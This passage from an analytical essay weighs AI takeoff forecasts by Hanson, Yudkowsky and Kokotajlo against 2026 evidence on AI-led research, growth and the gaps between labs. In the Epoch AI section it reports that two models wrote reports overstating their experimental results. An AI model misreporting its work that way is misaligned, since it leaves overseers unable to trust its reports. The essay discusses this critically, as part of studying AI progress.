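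The two men tried to find claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk more on them. They found no clear-cut disagreement that would be settled before very powerful AI arrived. People who disagree sharply about a takeoff may therefore make similar predictions for the years before it, which is one reason the record since 2008 is hard to score.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published a story about the next five years of AI. He began with the technology that existed, guessed what people would do with it the following year, and then guessed again from there. Collier (2026) went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

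He saw that a model trained to predict text would work as a chatbot, that a chatbot could be trained to write notes to itself while working on a problem, and that several such systems could check and direct one another. He called these groups "bureaucracies"; developers now call them agent frameworks. He expected companies to spend over $100 million on training and to earn it back in 2023. He wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run for longer, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. All of this was roughly right. He also foresaw US restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

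The misses were mostly outside AI research. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but nearly all the factories were late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI propaganda to divide Americans into groups that used entirely separate versions of the internet. He now thinks he was probably wrong, although he considers the effect of bots very hard to measure. He also expected developers to turn language models into agents by training them on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

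Collier wondered whether he had overestimated how quickly the physical world changes. He accepted that he had for chip factories, but denied exaggerating AI's spread more generally. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and he puts the real number in the billions.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is impressive partly because it was so specific. A forecast that AI would improve would also have been right, but nobody could have planned around it. However, Kokotajlo gave few probabilities, says he got the exact years right partly by luck, and admits that some passages were too vague to grade. He is also reviewing his own work. People reread the scenarios that turned out well, so nobody knows how many equally careful ones from 2021 have been forgotten.

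Kokotajlo's story supports combining trend extrapolation with causal reasoning. He extended trends in model size, drawing on Cotra's work, and then asked what each new ability would make possible. The causal reasoning did well over a few short steps that engineers could already take. Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement extends causal reasoning much further. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about *AI 2027*, his later scenario, which covers fewer years but more technological transitions, including an intelligence explosion.

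### How much AI research AI now does

The main question left over from 2008 is whether AI will speed up its own development, and companies have begun to publish evidence on it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

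The estimate uses a scale of automation proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "leading", one step below the top, Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous.

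The rise over six months is striking, even though the company's own model did the grading. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude's 26% took no time and the remaining work took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to check what Claude does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster in August, but not yet twice as fast.

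Research also requires ideas and judgement, and the evidence on AI's ability in these areas is mixed. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude and human researchers each chose what to do next at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Independent tests have been less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models came closer, but they had already been exposed to the method. *Can AI agents conduct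 open-ended AI research* (2026) gave agents two research questions that human teams had studied but not yet published on. The agents completed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These findings fit together if AI is now very good at carrying out research plans and much worse at coming up with them. A company can then hand over a large share of its tasks to AI and still depend on people for the ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that progress could run into other limits, such as a shortage of computing power or the need to collect real-world data, even if agents overcome this weakness.

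AI progress has sped up. Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests and has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before. The research group METR estimates the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best systems were completing many tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Wiblin warns that these are cleanly defined tasks of the kind AI does best. The speed-up also began before Claude led any appreciable share of the research. More computing power and a new way of training probably explain much of it, so it can't be used to estimate k, the strength of feedback in the toy model.

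Yudkowsky predicted that a process turned on itself would either flatline or explode. So far AI has contributed a rapidly growing share of the research while making it less than twice as fast, which is neither outcome. It is too early to call him wrong, because people still lead most of the research and the process is not yet fully turned on itself. His prediction can be tested once AI does nearly all of the work, including choosing what to try.

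### Output and productivity

No new growth mode is visible in official statistics. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. At that rate output doubles in about 16 years, close to the doubling time Hanson gave for the industrial economy as a whole. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for annual productivity growth over the past two years.

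Axios attributed part of the upward revision to companies' investment in AI. Building data centres raises output as building railways once did, but the productivity figures would look very different if AI were already replacing most human work. Kokotajlo had said that AI would add nothing to GDP growth by 2026, which was about right apart from the contribution of this investment, and slightly too pessimistic once that is counted.

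None of this counts against Hanson, who was much less sure of the next growth mode's date than of its speed. Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't help anyone choose between the theories, because they all predict it. It is equally compatible with the explosion around mid-century that Roodman's curve implies and with the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Yudkowsky didn't predict an early acceleration in growth either, because he expected the important change to happen inside an AI project.

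Hanson's account suggests looking for a small part of the economy that is growing extremely fast, and AI companies fit that description. By Wiblin's calculation, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 8,400% over five and a half months, and would equal world output in early 2028 if that rate continued. It can't continue for that long, and Hanson would expect most such sectors to slow down. There may already be signs of this. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune repeated in December 2026. Two months at one company is too little to show that the whole industry has slowed.

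### The gaps between developers

Hanson expected advances in AI to leak from one project to another, while Yudkowsky thought one project might leave all the others behind. So far the leaders have stayed close together. Willison (2025) observed in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's and OpenAI's systems both scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved the same five problems. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index of AI ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The gap is wider further down the index, where Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, compared with Claude's 65.

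This fits Hanson's forecast better than Yudkowsky's, and some of Hanson's reasons seem to be right. Companies publish their methods or infer one another's, buy chips from the same few suppliers and build systems of the same basic design. However, public rankings may understate the gaps between companies because they leave out unreleased models. Index scores also don't measure time or power, so they don't show how many months behind a company is or what its rival could do with the lead.

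The more serious limitation is that Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a runaway leader has only begun to apply. He expected a lead to grow through recursivity, with each round of output feeding into the next, and Claude has only recently begun to do much of the work of improving Claude. As AI takes over more of the research, the gaps between companies should widen if this feedback is strong, but stay about the same if knowledge still spreads between companies as fast as they produce it.

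### Why these results can't rank the methods

Most of the outcomes that forecasters have been graded on came about because large neural networks, trained with a great deal of computation, improved much faster than most people expected. This progress made Cyc look like a dead end, put AI ahead of brain emulation, raised scores on all the tests in the tournament, won Yudkowsky the Olympiad bet and made Kokotajlo's story look prescient. Anyone who predicted it therefore gets credit several times for one correct guess.

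The tournament shows how misleading this can be. The experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. For the other three achievements, the ratios were about 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A person who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts a weight of about 98%. But if one cause produced all four results, they are closer to a single observation with a typical ratio of about 2.8, and the weight should be about 74%. The right weight is probably in between. The calculation applies only to AI questions, since the groups were equally accurate overall.

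It also compares groups of people, so drawing conclusions about methods takes another step. Hanson favoured reference classes throughout, but he was right about converging designs and wrong about emulation. Yudkowsky reasoned about causes, and he was right about Cyc and wrong about computing power. To credit or blame a method for a forecast, one has to know that the forecast came from that method and that another competent person using it would have reached a similar answer. Hanson's prediction about converging designs comes nearest to meeting both conditions. Most of the others fail at least one.

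### Observations that would separate them

The next tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Forecasters who assign very low probabilities gain little credibility each time an event fails to occur and lose a lot if one does, so a long period without such events should count only slightly in their favour.

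Economic growth offers a clearer test of Christiano's gradual view. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky said he thought a doubling of world output within four years was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Such a doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to detect. If growth then accelerated until output doubled in weeks, with many companies and countries sharing in it, Hanson's series of growth modes would have passed a demanding test, because few other theories predict such a short doubling time.

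Yudkowsky's argument would be best supported if AI took over nearly all AI research and one developer then pulled far ahead within weeks or months, especially without a matching increase in its computing power. The strongest evidence against it would be years of AI doing nearly all the research while progress stayed slow enough for people to follow and rivals kept catching up. If economic output were still growing at 2 or 3% a year a decade after AI became able to do most intellectual work, electricity and the internet would have been the best of the proposed reference classes.

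Even these outcomes would mainly show whose picture of AI was right. A fair comparison of the methods would resemble the training experiment in the Good Judgment Project. Researchers would randomly assign forecasters to use either reference classes or causal models, have them write down their reasoning in advance, and ask them about many technologies that succeed or fail independently of one another.
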